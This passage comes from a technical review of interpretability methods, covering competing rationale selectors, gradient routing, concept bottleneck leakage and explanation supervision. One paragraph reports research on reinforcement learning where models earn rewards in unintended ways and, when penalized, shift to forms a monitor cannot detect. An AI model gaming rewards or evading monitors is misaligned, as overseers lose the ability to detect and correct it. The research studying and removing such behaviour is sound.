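An axis can respond to a simpler feature that accompanies its concept. When Chen and colleagues applied the method to the second layer, the images with the highest scores for "airplane" generally showed a white or grey object on a blue background, and a blue bed ranked higher for "airplane" than for "bed". In the sixteenth layer, the top images did show the right objects, but later layers receive every axis, so the network can still use information about airplanes from other axes. Whitening removes correlation between axes but not every kind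 of dependence. For example, if one axis is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and another is its square, the two are uncorrelated, although the first determines the second. Concept bottleneck models, also from 2020, restrict the prediction to labelled concepts instead of giving later layers every axis.

### Word selectors that compete

For text, the method most similar to MEGAN's channels marks separate words for and against a conclusion. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) train one selector for each class, so a product review can have one set of marked words for "positive" and another for "negative", whatever its actual label.

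The selector for "positive" works in two modes. In factual mode it marks words in positive reviews, and in counterfactual mode it marks words in negative ones. A third network, the discriminator d, sees only the marked words and estimates the probability that they come from a positive review. If g_f and g_c are the two modes and the classes are equally common, the discriminator minimizes

−½ · E[log d(g_f(X)) | positive] − ½ · E[log(1 − d(g_c(X))) | negative]

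Both modes of the selector are trained to make d as high as possible while marking roughly a preset share of the text, preferably in unbroken passages. The selector for "negative" is trained the same way with the classes reversed.

An example with invented word frequencies shows why this favours informative words. Suppose "excellent" occurs in 30 per cent of positive reviews and 5 per cent of negative ones, while 90 per cent of each contain a comma. If the factual mode marks commas, the counterfactual mode can mark them equally often, so the best estimate for a marked comma is 50 per cent. If the factual mode marks "excellent", the counterfactual mode can match it in only 5 per cent of negative reviews, so the best estimate for a marked "excellent" is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.05), or 86 per cent. Chang and colleagues prove a general version of this result, assuming that words occur independently of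 each other and that the selector marks them independently.

Older selectors were trained cooperatively with a classifier, and the pair could develop a code, such as selecting a comma for one class and a full stop for the other. The game removes the advantage of this code, but selectors can still choose proxies, because a word only has to be more common in one class. MEGAN probably treated the word "criminals" as negative because of the adjectives around it, and that word could be selected as a proxy here too.

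On negative reviews, MEGAN's classification loss pushes the positive channel to be empty, whereas Chang and colleagues' game trains the positive selector to find the most convincing positive words. This preserves opposing evidence, which a loss term that pushes channels to be empty can suppress. However, the selectors produce evidence for whichever class a user asks about, and no separate prediction depends on the words they mark, so a score like Fidelity* doesn't apply.

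On Amazon book reviews with separate lists of pros and cons, the words marked for the correct class reached an F1 score of 43.6 against the annotations, compared with 29.5 for an older method with a single selector and 39.8 for a post-hoc method with one selector per class. For the opposite class, a slightly larger share of the marked words matched the annotations than with the post-hoc method (72 against 70 per cent), but they covered less of the annotated text (20 against 36 per cent), partly because the selector marked fewer words.

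In a harder test, the method had to find opinions about a single aspect of a beer or hotel, and it got the best results on five of the six aspects. The exception was beer aroma, where its F1 was 40.1, compared with 57.3 for the older method. Chang and colleagues suggest that the annotated passages contained mixed opinions, and that the selector sometimes marked words about other aspects to fill its quota. Something similar happened with hotel cleanliness. Readers shown the words marked for the opposite class misjudged the reviewer's opinion 69 per cent of the time, but these words, though they had the right polarity, often came from remarks about something else. MEGAN's channel for harmless molecules was under similar pressure, because its loss also required it to mark something.

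Cooperating selectors still had problems after *A Game Theoretic Approach*. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) analyses how a selector and a classifier can lock each other into a poor choice of words. The classifier adapts to the words it receives, which makes any other selection look worse. Explanation flipping can similarly persist once MEGAN's prediction network has adapted to the swapped channels.

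### Examples that update only chosen weights

The methods so far add an objective for the part they want to control. Gradient routing instead controls where the network learns from each example. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, leave both the loss and the prediction unchanged and block some of the gradients on their way back through the network. For an intermediate quantity v, the ordinary gradient adds up one term for every later quantity u that uses v. The routed version gives each term a weight α:

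∂̃L/∂̃v = Σ_u α_vu · ∂̃L/∂̃u · ∂u/∂v

The tildes mark routed gradients. The designers choose α for each example. A value of 1 lets the gradient through and 0 blocks it.

Suppose a network predicts a + b, the correct answer is 1, and both weights start at 0. Ordinary training with squared error raises both weights to 0.5. If the designers route this example to b, the prediction still uses both weights but only b changes, so training ends with a = 0 and b = 1. An unlabelled example of the same kind then produces no error, so a stays at 0 even though nobody routed that example. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Because of it, designers may need to label only some of the relevant examples.

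In their first experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to the last 16, with an L1 penalty on all 32. They also trained a separate decoder on the last 16 numbers alone. In all 20 runs it could reconstruct 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced almost the same blurred image every time. Without routing, a code learned from only one set of digits was good enough to reconstruct the other.

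Absorption can also broaden the meaning of a part. In a language model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single dimension of the internal representation. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with this dimension included Oregon, Texas and Florida. This broadening helps someone who wants to remove a whole topic using a few labels, but it makes "California" a poor description of the dimension.

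A larger experiment routed 20 words related to virology to a small group of neurons in a model with 0.7 billion weights. Deleting these neurons raised the loss on hazardous biology texts by 1.69, but it raised the loss on general web text more, by 1.94. The neurons had evidently contributed to much more than virology. A specific effect on biology appeared only after brief training on web text and two of the biology texts, when the loss was 0.18 above its original value on the biology texts and 0.03 above on web text.

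In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) identified one way that information can get past a gradient block. Suppose a neuron has the value h = a · x and the next layer multiplies h by c. Blocking the gradient at h stops an example from changing a, but the example still changes c, because the gradient for c is h times the gradient of the next layer, which the block doesn't affect. Shilov and colleagues instead compute all gradients normally and then set those of the protected weights to zero. On some of the other data, they also switch off the dedicated part of the network so that the rest learns to work without it.

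They tested this on a model with 64 million weights, trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish routed to a removable part. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens (words or pieces of words), unlabelled. After they removed the part, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled amount. This share stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent when up to 40 per cent of the Spanish text was unlabelled.

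*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to one removable module per topic. Text on a topic always updates its module and, with a set probability, the shared core as well. A model's score is the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. On children's stories, topics whose modules were kept scored 0.95, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. In one comparison, a topic still scored 0.61 after its module was removed, and filtering did no better, at 0.65. The core had learned most of what any story requires, so a topic's module held only the rest. Models with up to 5 billion weights matched filtering about as closely.

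*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies gradient routing to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards and may find unintended ways to earn them. When a monitor flags a sample, only a removable adapter learns from it. The main training never optimizes the output of the remaining part alone, so that part may not work without the adapter. That part therefore also trains by itself on separate tasks. The method largely removed the unintended behaviour, including forms the monitor could not detect. Penalizing flagged samples instead taught the model to use the undetected forms.

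Co-training already uses a simple kind of routing, because the regression loss multiplies the unselected channel by 0, but the prediction loss still updates both channels on every graph. A routed MEGAN could also block the prediction loss's gradient to the unselected channel, so that a molecule with low solubility would change only the negative channel's mask. This would break the symmetry between the channels without a target for the channel sum. However, it would not require the negative channel to mark evidence for a low value, because the routing rule does not refer to polarity.

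### How the methods compare

The table includes both forms of co-training. "Silent" means that a channel, filter, axis or module produces little or no output.

| Method | What supplies the meaning | Must the prediction pass through the channel? | Does training make it silent on other examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-training, regression | side of the reference value | yes, through the two channels together | no, apart from the sparsity loss |
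| Co-training, classification | class label | yes, through all channels together | yes |
| Interpretable filters (2017) | class label, matched to each filter during training | yes, through all filters together | yes |
| Class-specific filters (2020) | class label, through learned or fixed gates | yes, but with all gates open at test time | only indirectly |
| Concept whitening (2020) | separate set of example images | no, other axes can carry the same information | only indirectly |
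| Class-wise rationales (2019) | class label and a competing selector | there is no separate prediction | no, it has to find evidence there too |
| Gradient routing (2024) | labels on chosen examples or words | depends on where the designers place the part | no, apart from an L1 penalty in the digit experiment |
| Routing with removable parts (2025 and 2026) | labels on topics, or flags from a monitor | no, the rest of the network can predict without it | no, but training often switches it off |

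## Concept labels as assigned meanings, and what leaks past them

Explanation co-training needs no labels for individual features. If people have labelled the features, designers can train each output directly on its assigned meaning. A concept bottleneck model has one output for each named concept, such as "black wing", and uses only these outputs to make its final prediction, such as the species of a bird. A network with concept whitening does not have this restriction. Early versions of the bottleneck design date from 2009, and Koh and colleagues gave it its current form in 2020.

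### Training and correcting the concept outputs

The model has two parts. The encoder g turns an input x into concept outputs ĉ, and the head f turns these into a prediction ŷ = f(ĉ). Each training example has a correct answer y and human labels c for the concepts, usually 1 for present and 0 for absent. The concept loss L_c compares ĉ with c, and the prediction loss L_y compares ŷ with y. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train the two parts:

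- In independent training, the encoder learns from the concept labels and the head learns from the true concepts. The head does not receive the encoder's outputs until both parts are finished.
- In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the head then learns from the encoder's outputs.
- In joint training, both parts learn together from the total loss λ · L_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y).

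The weight λ has the same role as γ in MEGAN. If λ is 0, the concept labels have no influence and the model is an ordinary network.

The head can receive three kinds of concept output. A hard output is 0 or 1, a soft output is a probability, and a logit is the unbounded number that a sigmoid function turns into a probability. Models with hard outputs usually use independent training, while models with soft or logit outputs usually use joint training.

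A person can correct the outputs while the model is in use, which researchers call an intervention. If a radiologist sees bone spurs that the model has missed, she sets the bone-spur output to 1 and the head makes a new prediction. This works as intended only if the head uses that output solely as an indicator of whether bone spurs are present.

### Extra information in a graded output

Concept leakage occurs when a concept output contains more information about the task than the true concept does. Interconcept leakage is a separate problem, in which an output contains more information about other concepts than the true concept does. (Neither is the same as explanation leakage between MEGAN's channels.)

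Parisini and colleagues show both problems on a small artificial dataset with two concepts, where the task is to say whether either is present. In a hard model, the outputs for concept 1 mostly lay near 0 and 1. In a soft model with λ = 1, these outputs also varied with concept 2 and with the correct answer. With λ = 0.01, their distribution looked more like the answer's than the concept's.

The next table shows how this can happen, with invented outputs for concept 1. All four combinations are equally common.

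| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Either present? | Clean output | Leaky output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | no | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| absent | present | yes | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| present | absent | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| present | present | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Both outputs always predict concept 1 correctly when rounded to 0 or 1. But the leaky output is above 0.25 exactly when either concept is present, so a head could solve the whole task from this one number.

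We can measure the difference in bits. The entropy H(y), which is the uncertainty about the answer, is 0.81 bits here. The mutual information I(c₁; y) is the amount by which knowing concept 1 reduces that uncertainty. The true concept reduces it by 0.31 bits, or 38 per cent, and the leaky output reduces it by all 0.81 bits.

Joint training with a small λ does little to prevent this. In the second row, changing the output from 0.1 to 0.4 raises the concept loss from 0.11 to 0.51, which raises the average over the four rows by 0.10. With λ = 0.01, this adds only 0.001 to the total loss. The change also gives the head a second source of information about concept 2, which helps when that concept's own output is unreliable.

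The leak also means that an accurate correction can make the answer wrong. Suppose the head answers "yes" whenever output 1 is above 0.25. For an input from the second row, it correctly answers "yes". If a person then corrects output 1 to its true value, 0, the answer changes to "no", which is wrong.

### Measuring leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes how two papers from 2021 brought the problem to wider attention. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that influence an output, and found that accurate concept outputs did not necessarily rely on features of the concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that a head can extract information about other concepts or the task from soft outputs.

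*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the second of these papers also found weaker leakage with hard outputs. A 0-or-1 output can carry extra information if its errors depend on the answer. But a head trained independently on true concepts wasn't trained on these errors, so it can't have learned to use them. Parisini and colleagues therefore treat independently trained hard models as free of leakage.

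Their score for concept leakage compares each output with its true concept:

CTL_i = max(0, I(ĉ_i; y)/H(y) − I(c_i; y)/H(y))

For the leaky output in the table, this is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. A similar score covers leakage between concepts:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j)/√(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j)/√(H(c_i)H(c_j)))

If output 2 leaks in the same way as output 1, the two outputs share 1 bit and each has an entropy of 1.5 bits, so the score is 0.67. The true concepts are independent, so they share no information.

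Makonnen and colleagues instead measure leakage over all outputs together:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

This is the information about the answer that the outputs add for someone who already knows every true concept. In the example it is zero, because the two true concepts already determine the answer. The measure detects only information from outside the concept list. Parisini and colleagues describe such a case in medicine, where a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the biopsy concepts, so after training an output such as tumour grade can also carry clues about spread.

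To test their measure, Makonnen and colleagues constructed artificial concept outputs with 30 levels of leakage. The estimates generally fell as the true leakage fell, most reliably when XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, estimated the two entropies. Some estimates were negative, although true leakage cannot be, so small estimates are best read with caution.

Ordinary accuracy scores can miss severe leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft models on images of three-dimensional shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both got nearly every concept and every answer right. When the true values replaced all concept outputs, the model with λ = 0.1 remained accurate, but the accuracy of the model with λ = 0.01 fell to about 33 per cent.

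Across eight datasets, some of them variants of each other, the accuracy lost through full correction had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.84 with CTL and 0.41 to 0.86 with ICL. Part of this agreement probably comes from λ, which differed between the models and affects both the accuracy loss and these measures. An older measure, the oracle impurity score, did worse, with a correlation of −0.06 on images of skin lesions. But *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) found that the same score tracked hidden information well across different kinds of model, with rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.90. The two results are compatible, since a model can store information that its head hardly uses.

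Parisini and colleagues also looked for the causes of leakage. Raising λ reduced it but never to zero, and above a λ of about 10 some models failed to learn the task or leaked more again. Logits leaked more than probabilities. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and choosing a task too complex for a linear head increased it in 7 of 9. In both cases the head cannot solve the task from the true concepts alone, so training compensates by changing the concept outputs.

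### The defence of leakage

Critics of leakage argue that it destroys the assigned meaning of an output and makes corrections unreliable. In the biopsy example, a doctor who corrects the tumour grade may also erase the model's clue that the cancer has spread. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can do harm but argues that it doesn't have to, and that a useful model often needs some.

The argument starts from incomplete concept lists, which are common because labels are expensive and nobody knows in advance which concepts a task will require. The standard test uses photographs of 200 bird species with 112 labelled attributes. With only 22 of these attributes, an independently trained model identified 47.6 per cent of the birds, while a leaky model identified 73.3 per cent.

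Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if each concept's representation Ĉ_i splits into a part C̄_i, which corrections change, and a residual R_i, which they leave alone. Two conditions must hold:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i)

The subscript −i means "all concepts except i". The sufficiency condition requires the residuals to contain all the task-relevant information in the input that is missing from the concept list. The localization condition requires concept i's own contribution to the answer to be in the part that a correction changes.

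To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds an intervention loss L_int, which is the prediction loss after the true values have replaced all concept outputs. If corrections change only C̄ and the head is flexible enough, the lowest value of this loss for a given encoder is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The first term on the right does not depend on the network, so lowering the loss means raising I(Y; R | C), which is sufficiency. The proof assumes localization. For this assumption, Espinosa Zarlenga relies on the hypothesis that networks prefer simple solutions and that using the corrected part is simpler than storing the concept again elsewhere.

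The experiments support this to some degree. The leaky model in the bird test was a hybrid with 22 concept outputs and 500 unlabelled ones. When trained with the intervention loss, it identified concepts about as well as the independent model (an AUC of 93.7 per cent against 93.9 per cent) and became more accurate as the experimenters corrected its concepts. Even a network trained with no concept loss learned to respond to corrections. The neurons that represented the concepts during these corrections predicted them with an average AUC of 80.8 per cent.

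These results show that leakage doesn't always make corrections useless. The effect of a correction depends on whether it overwrites the leaked information. In the two-concept example, the person replaces the number that contains the clue about concept 2, whereas in the hybrid model the 500 additional outputs stay unchanged. In Espinosa Zarlenga's results on animal photographs with 9 of 85 attributes, jointly trained soft models without additional outputs lost accuracy as corrections accumulated, despite the intervention loss.

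The hybrid model is a weaker defence of leakage inside concept outputs, because its 22 labelled outputs might contain no extra information, in which case CTL would be zero. Espinosa Zarlenga counts the model's additional outputs as leakage, whereas Parisini and colleagues list them as one way to deal with an incomplete concept list, as long as the model does not rely on them too heavily. The two sides' disagreement about this model is therefore partly about what the word "leakage" covers.

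Concept embedding models are a better test because they store extra information in the concept representations themselves. They represent each concept by two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects one of them. Corrections improve their accuracy, but Parisini and colleagues doubt that the improvement comes only from fixing the concept. Training includes corrected examples, in which the selected list always matches the concept's true label, so the matching list can come to hold more information about the answer. Parisini and colleagues found this "alignment leakage" in two of five datasets. Where it occurs, accuracy rises after a correction partly because the selected list contains this extra information. The intervention loss also trains on corrected examples, so it could have the same effect.

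Espinosa Zarlenga's second reply is that nobody can test whether leakage reduces interpretability without a measurable definition of interpretability, and that the leaky hybrid does well by the usual measures. On average, the five largest weights in the hybrid's head for each species included 4.31 of the five that the independent model used. Two independent models trained from different starting weights shared 4.45, and a hybrid trained without the intervention loss shared only 2.01 with the independent model. But this comparison covers only the largest individual weights, and five hundred small contributions from unlabelled outputs can together outweigh five large ones.

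Parisini and colleagues' definition requires that a person be able to trace each prediction to the values of the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. A hard model is an exception, because its 22 zeros and ones completely determine its prediction, even when the prediction is wrong. They can't explain the bird's true species, however. In the leaky hybrid, two birds with the same concept outputs can receive different predictions, and the named concepts don't explain the difference.

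Leaked information may also include accidental correlations that fail on new data. Espinosa Zarlenga considers this safety concern legitimate but sets it aside because it applies to all neural networks. For high-risk uses, Parisini and colleagues advise against a concept-based model if the concepts don't suffice for the task and no further labels are available. Espinosa Zarlenga would rather have an accurate model with a partial explanation. That may be reasonable for identifying birds, but a doctor who corrects one concept needs to know what else the correction changes.

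### Three remedies and their costs

Hard outputs remove the values between 0 and 1. How much this lowers accuracy depends on the concept list. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared soft and hard models on the bird photographs with the full list and found almost the same accuracy (67.5 per cent for soft and 67.3 for hard). On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of everyday objects and animals, the figures were 39.3 and 38.0 per cent.

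Park's own model recovers some accuracy by representing how concepts occur together. It assumes that each image belongs to one of several hidden types, and that concepts are independent within a type. Suppose two types of portrait are equally likely. Earrings have a probability of 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, and a necklace has a probability of 0.75 in the first and 0.25 in the second. The probability of a necklace is 0.5 at first. If a person confirms the earrings, the first type becomes 90 per cent likely, and the probability of a necklace rises to 0.9 · 0.75 + 0.1 · 0.25 = 0.70. The model can therefore calculate exactly how one correction changes the probabilities of the other concepts. It identified 72.4 per cent of the birds, and Park reports that it does not leak. However, binary concepts alone do not guarantee that, because the model's prediction is an average over possible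 combinations of zeros and ones, and the weights in this average are graded.

A second remedy limits the information in each output. Almudévar and colleagues point out that the concept loss trains an output to contain its concept but doesn't keep other information out. They add a penalty that pulls the output μ towards a fixed value m, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Given the noise they add to the outputs, the penalty is (μ − m)²/2. When the concept is absent, the penalty is 2 for an output of −1 and 0 for an output of −3. Any variation in μ that the concept doesn't explain therefore increases the loss.

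To test this, they omitted some factors that affect the task from the concept list and measured how much information about them the representations still contained. The table shows this as a percentage of the uncertainty about each omitted factor, for images of objects on a robot arm (MPI3D) and for the birds. "Autoregressive" is a model with hard outputs that predicts its concepts one after another.

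| Model | MPI3D: hidden information | MPI3D: task accuracy | Birds: hidden information | Birds: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Autoregressive | 28.2% | 24.2% | 3.9% | 75.5% |
| Weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The autoregressive model's representation still contains the hidden information, because the rounding comes afterwards, but the model's head can't use that information. On MPI3D the listed concepts carry little information about the task, and nearly all the accuracy above 25 per cent came from leakage, so any method that removes the leakage must also lose that accuracy. Accuracy falls much less on the bird data. Correcting many concepts sometimes made the standard model worse, while models with a weak or medium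 penalty benefited most from corrections.

The third remedy restricts which concepts each answer can depend on. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, let designers draw a graph of the permitted connections and remove all others from the network. They tested this approach on pictures of clothing with eight concepts such as "tops" and "shoes". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all count as tops, so knowing every true concept is enough to classify only 60 per cent of the pictures correctly, yet a standard bottleneck model reached 91.2 per cent.

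Kalampalikis and colleagues define leakage as this surplus over the best possible accuracy with true concepts. When they constrained only the connections between concepts, the surplus was 30.3 percentage points. Making mutually exclusive concepts compete for probability reduced it to 7.6 points, and limiting the concepts available to each class reduced it to zero. A surplus of zero does not prove that nothing leaks, because other errors can lower accuracy enough to offset a small leak. In principle, a graded output for "tops" could still distinguish a T-shirt from a pullover. The method also requires designers who know which connections are right.

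To regain accuracy, Kalampalikis and colleagues add a side channel of unlabelled information, much like the one in the hybrid model. They switch it off at random during training so that the head learns to rely on the concepts. This brought accuracy on the clothing pictures to 92.4 per cent. They also measure how much of the total contribution to the model's predictions comes from the concepts. When that share is near zero, corrections have no effect. The same measure would be a better test of Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid than a comparison of its five largest weights.

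### Labels for only part of the data

Few datasets have a label for every concept on every example. Designers can still use the joint loss by counting the concept loss only where a label exists:

L = average over b of [L_y,b + λ · Σ_i m_bi · L_c,bi]

Here m_bi is 1 if someone has labelled concept i on example b and 0 otherwise, the same kind of switch that kgcnn uses to select a channel in regression. On an unlabelled example, only the prediction loss affects the concept outputs directly, and the labels help only through weights that all examples share. If one example in ten has labels, the concept loss is on average a tenth as strong as with full labels. Since a low λ increases leakage, sparse labels probably do too, unless the designers raise λ to compensate. If the labelled examples look different from the rest, for instance because they all come from one hospital, the network could also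 produce clean outputs for that hospital's images and leaky ones for the others.

The missing labels can also come from a model trained on images and text. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared such labels with human ones. On the birds, the model Grounding DINO had a precision of 0.97 (the share of its positive labels that were right) and a recall of 0.90 (the share of present concepts that it found). On artificial images of coloured shapes, the best of the three labelling models, CLIP, had a precision of only 0.32 and a recall of 0.30.

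Models trained on poor labels could still predict well. On the shapes, a bottleneck model that learned its concepts from CLIP had an F1 score of 0.96 on the task, close to the 0.99 of a model with human labels. Debole and colleagues measured leakage by ranking the concepts from least to most relevant and checking how much better a simple classifier did with the first few predicted concepts than with the true values of the same concepts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model with CLIP's labels scored 0.64 and the one with human labels scored 0.18. On photographs of celebrities, leakage reached 0.99 with labels from another model and was 0.41 with human labels. The birds were an exception, with leakage of at most 0.02 for machine labels and 0.10 for human labels. A low score can also mean that the outputs contain little information, so it is not evidence that they have their assigned meanings.

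### Right answers from the wrong concepts

A reasoning shortcut is a way to predict the task correctly from concepts with the wrong meanings. Kalampalikis and colleagues describe leakage as related to this problem, but a shortcut does not require any extra information. The task with two concepts has at least two shortcuts, shown here with hard outputs:

| True concepts | Either present? | Swapped outputs | Merged outputs |
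|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | yes | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | yes | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | yes | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the swapped version, each output represents the other concept. In the merged version, both outputs mean "either is present". A head that checks whether any output is 1 gets every answer right in both versions, so training on the prediction loss alone can't rule out either version. The swap is the counterpart of explanation flipping in MEGAN, but a loss like MEGAN's explanation loss could not correct it, because both concepts have the same relation to the answer and no rule based on the answer alone could tell them apart. A graph of permitted connections doesn't help either, since both concepts connect to the same answer.

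Leakage scores detect only one of the two shortcuts. The merged outputs have a CTL of 0.62 and an ICL of 1. Both scores are 0 for the swapped outputs, because each output contains exactly as much information about the answer as the concept it is supposed to represent. Comparing the outputs with concept labels reveals the swap, because each output matches its label only half the time.

A few labels can be enough to rule out both shortcuts, but only if some are on examples with exactly one of the two concepts. When both concepts are present or both are absent, the swapped and merged outputs match the labels perfectly, so they don't increase the concept loss. If the two concepts differ in 2 per cent of the data, a random sample of 100 labelled examples has a 13 per cent chance of containing no example with just one of them. Annotators with a limited budget should therefore look for examples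 that contain only one of two concepts that usually occur together.

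## Training on explanations that people have marked or written

Concept labels give each output a name, but they don't show which parts of an input justify an answer. People can supply that information by marking the relevant part of an image or molecule, or by writing a reason for the label. Explanation supervision trains a model to match these explanations. It uses an explanation as the training target, whereas co-training uses a simplified version of the task.

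This training can make a model's explanations more like the given ones, and it can make the model's predictions depend on the evidence that the explanations show. The first effect can occur without the second, as when a network learns to highlight menthol's hydroxyl group but still estimates solubility by counting atoms.

### A loss for marked regions

Most methods for marked regions add one term to the prediction loss:

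L = L_pred + λ · d(M, M′)

M is the model's explanation, M′ is the given one, d is a distance such as the mean absolute difference, and λ is a weight. If a chemist marks only the oxygen in menthol, M′ is 1 for that node and 0 for the other ten. For a mask with 0.6 on the oxygen and 0.2 on every other node, the absolute differences add up to 0.4 + 10 · 0.2 = 2.4, so the mean is 0.22. The loss raises the oxygen's importance and lowers that of every carbon atom. Co-training's explanation loss can't distinguish between the nodes of a molecule because it compares only the sum of their importances with a target, but it doesn't need anyone to mark the atoms.

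MEGAN already has masks that this loss can train. With the true motifs as targets, the masks became almost perfect on coloured graphs. Most other networks have no mask, so researchers calculate an explanation from the network's gradients, which measure how much a small change in each part of the input would change the output. The gradients depend on the network's weights, so training the gradients also changes the function that makes the predictions.

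*Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) sets a stricter condition. An explanation is aligned with a prediction if the model calculates the prediction from it, in the form ŷ = g(π, z), where z lists features that people can interpret, π lists their attributions, and g is a simple function. Suppose a molecule has one hydroxyl group and two carbon rings, so z = (1, 2), and the model gives these features attributions of 0.5 and −0.3. If g multiplies each feature by its attribution and adds the results, the prediction is 0.5 · 1 − 0.3 · 2 = −0.1. Changing either attribution changes the prediction.

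A gradient map does not meet this condition, because the network makes its prediction without the map. MEGAN does use its masks to predict, but they weight node embeddings that people can't read, and F is not a simple function. According to the paper, attributions can become meaningful as a side effect of accurate prediction, but alignment has to come from the model's design.

### GNES and the source of its targets

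GNES (GNN Explanation Supervision) applied the joint loss to graphs in 2021. In the form that Teufel and colleagues give, the importance of node n is

M_n = ‖ReLU(φ(∂y/∂F_n) · ψ(F_n))‖

F_n is the list of numbers at the node in one layer, and ∂y/∂F_n lists the rate at which the output changes with each number. The user chooses the functions φ and ψ, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Suppose F_n is (2, 1), the rates are (0.5, −3), and φ and ψ leave their inputs unchanged. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry gives (1, −3). ReLU turns this into (1, 0), so the importance is 1 and doesn't reflect the second number's large negative effect.

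Teufel and colleagues compared MEGAN with GNES. They had to write their own GNES code because the published code supported only two-class classification and processed one graph at a time. They also tried a version of GNES that uses absolute values in place of ReLU. This version gives the node an importance of √10, or about 3.2, but does not show that the node's main effect is negative.

The loss can only train an explanation if its gradient reaches the network's weights. As Etemadyrad, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Global explanation supervision for Graph Neural Networks*, point out, this excludes methods such as GNNExplainer, which run a separate search for every explanation. They also describe two further terms in the GNES loss that need no annotations. One is a sparsity penalty, and the other makes the node and edge explanations consistent:

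L_con = 1/(2N²) · Σ_ij E_ij · A_ij · (M_i − M_j)²

N is the number of nodes, A_ij is 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j, and E_ij is the importance of that edge. If two neighbouring nodes have importances of 0.9 and 0.4, their squared difference is 0.25. This adds 0.20 to the sum if the edge has an importance of 0.8, and 0.025 if it has an importance of 0.1. These terms also apply to unmarked graphs, so GNES can work when only a small part of the data, such as 10 per cent, is annotated.

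Etemadyrad and colleagues extended GNES to explanations that apply to a whole class and tested this on brain scans, with brain regions as nodes. The explanations changed much more than the accuracy did. The best version raised accuracy at identifying people with autism from 73.0 to 74.4 per cent, while the mean squared difference between the model's node explanation and the given one fell from 0.237 to 0.191. When the task was to tell women from men by the physical connections in their brains, accuracy rose from 82.9 to 83.8 per cent and the difference fell from 0.238 to 0.101.

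These scores measure agreement with earlier research. The targets for autism were the ten connections that contributed most to classification in another study. The targets for age came from 95 people between 19 and 85, while the network had to tell people in their twenties from people aged 29 to 35. If the network had found a different but real distinction between the groups, the explanation loss would have penalized a faithful explanation of it. The loss rewards plausible explanations, but it rewards faithful ones only where the network relies on the same evidence as the earlier research.

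In chemistry, *ACES-GNN* (2025) applies explanation supervision to activity cliffs, which are pairs of similar molecules with very different potency. It reports better predictions and attributions for these molecules across 30 drug targets. For a similar pair, MEGAN's masks did not mark the one methyl group that determined whether a molecule clumped. Supervision could address this directly if chemists know which part of the molecule to mark.

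### Why the added loss often fails to raise accuracy

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that joint losses of this kind do not raise test accuracy in practice, partly because the calculated attributions are unreliable. Some popular methods fail basic checks of whether they reflect the model at all, and training can then improve the attribution without changing what the network relies on. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* gives a similar warning and leaves the effect of unfaithful explanations for future work.

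The other reason is that the two losses can push the weights in opposite directions. Suppose a weight w controls how much a network uses a shortcut, the prediction loss is (w − 1)², and the explanation loss is w². With λ = 1, the gradients at w = 0.5 are −1 and +1, which cancel, so training stops with the shortcut half in use. With λ = 0.1, training stops at w = 0.91, and the explanation loss has little effect.

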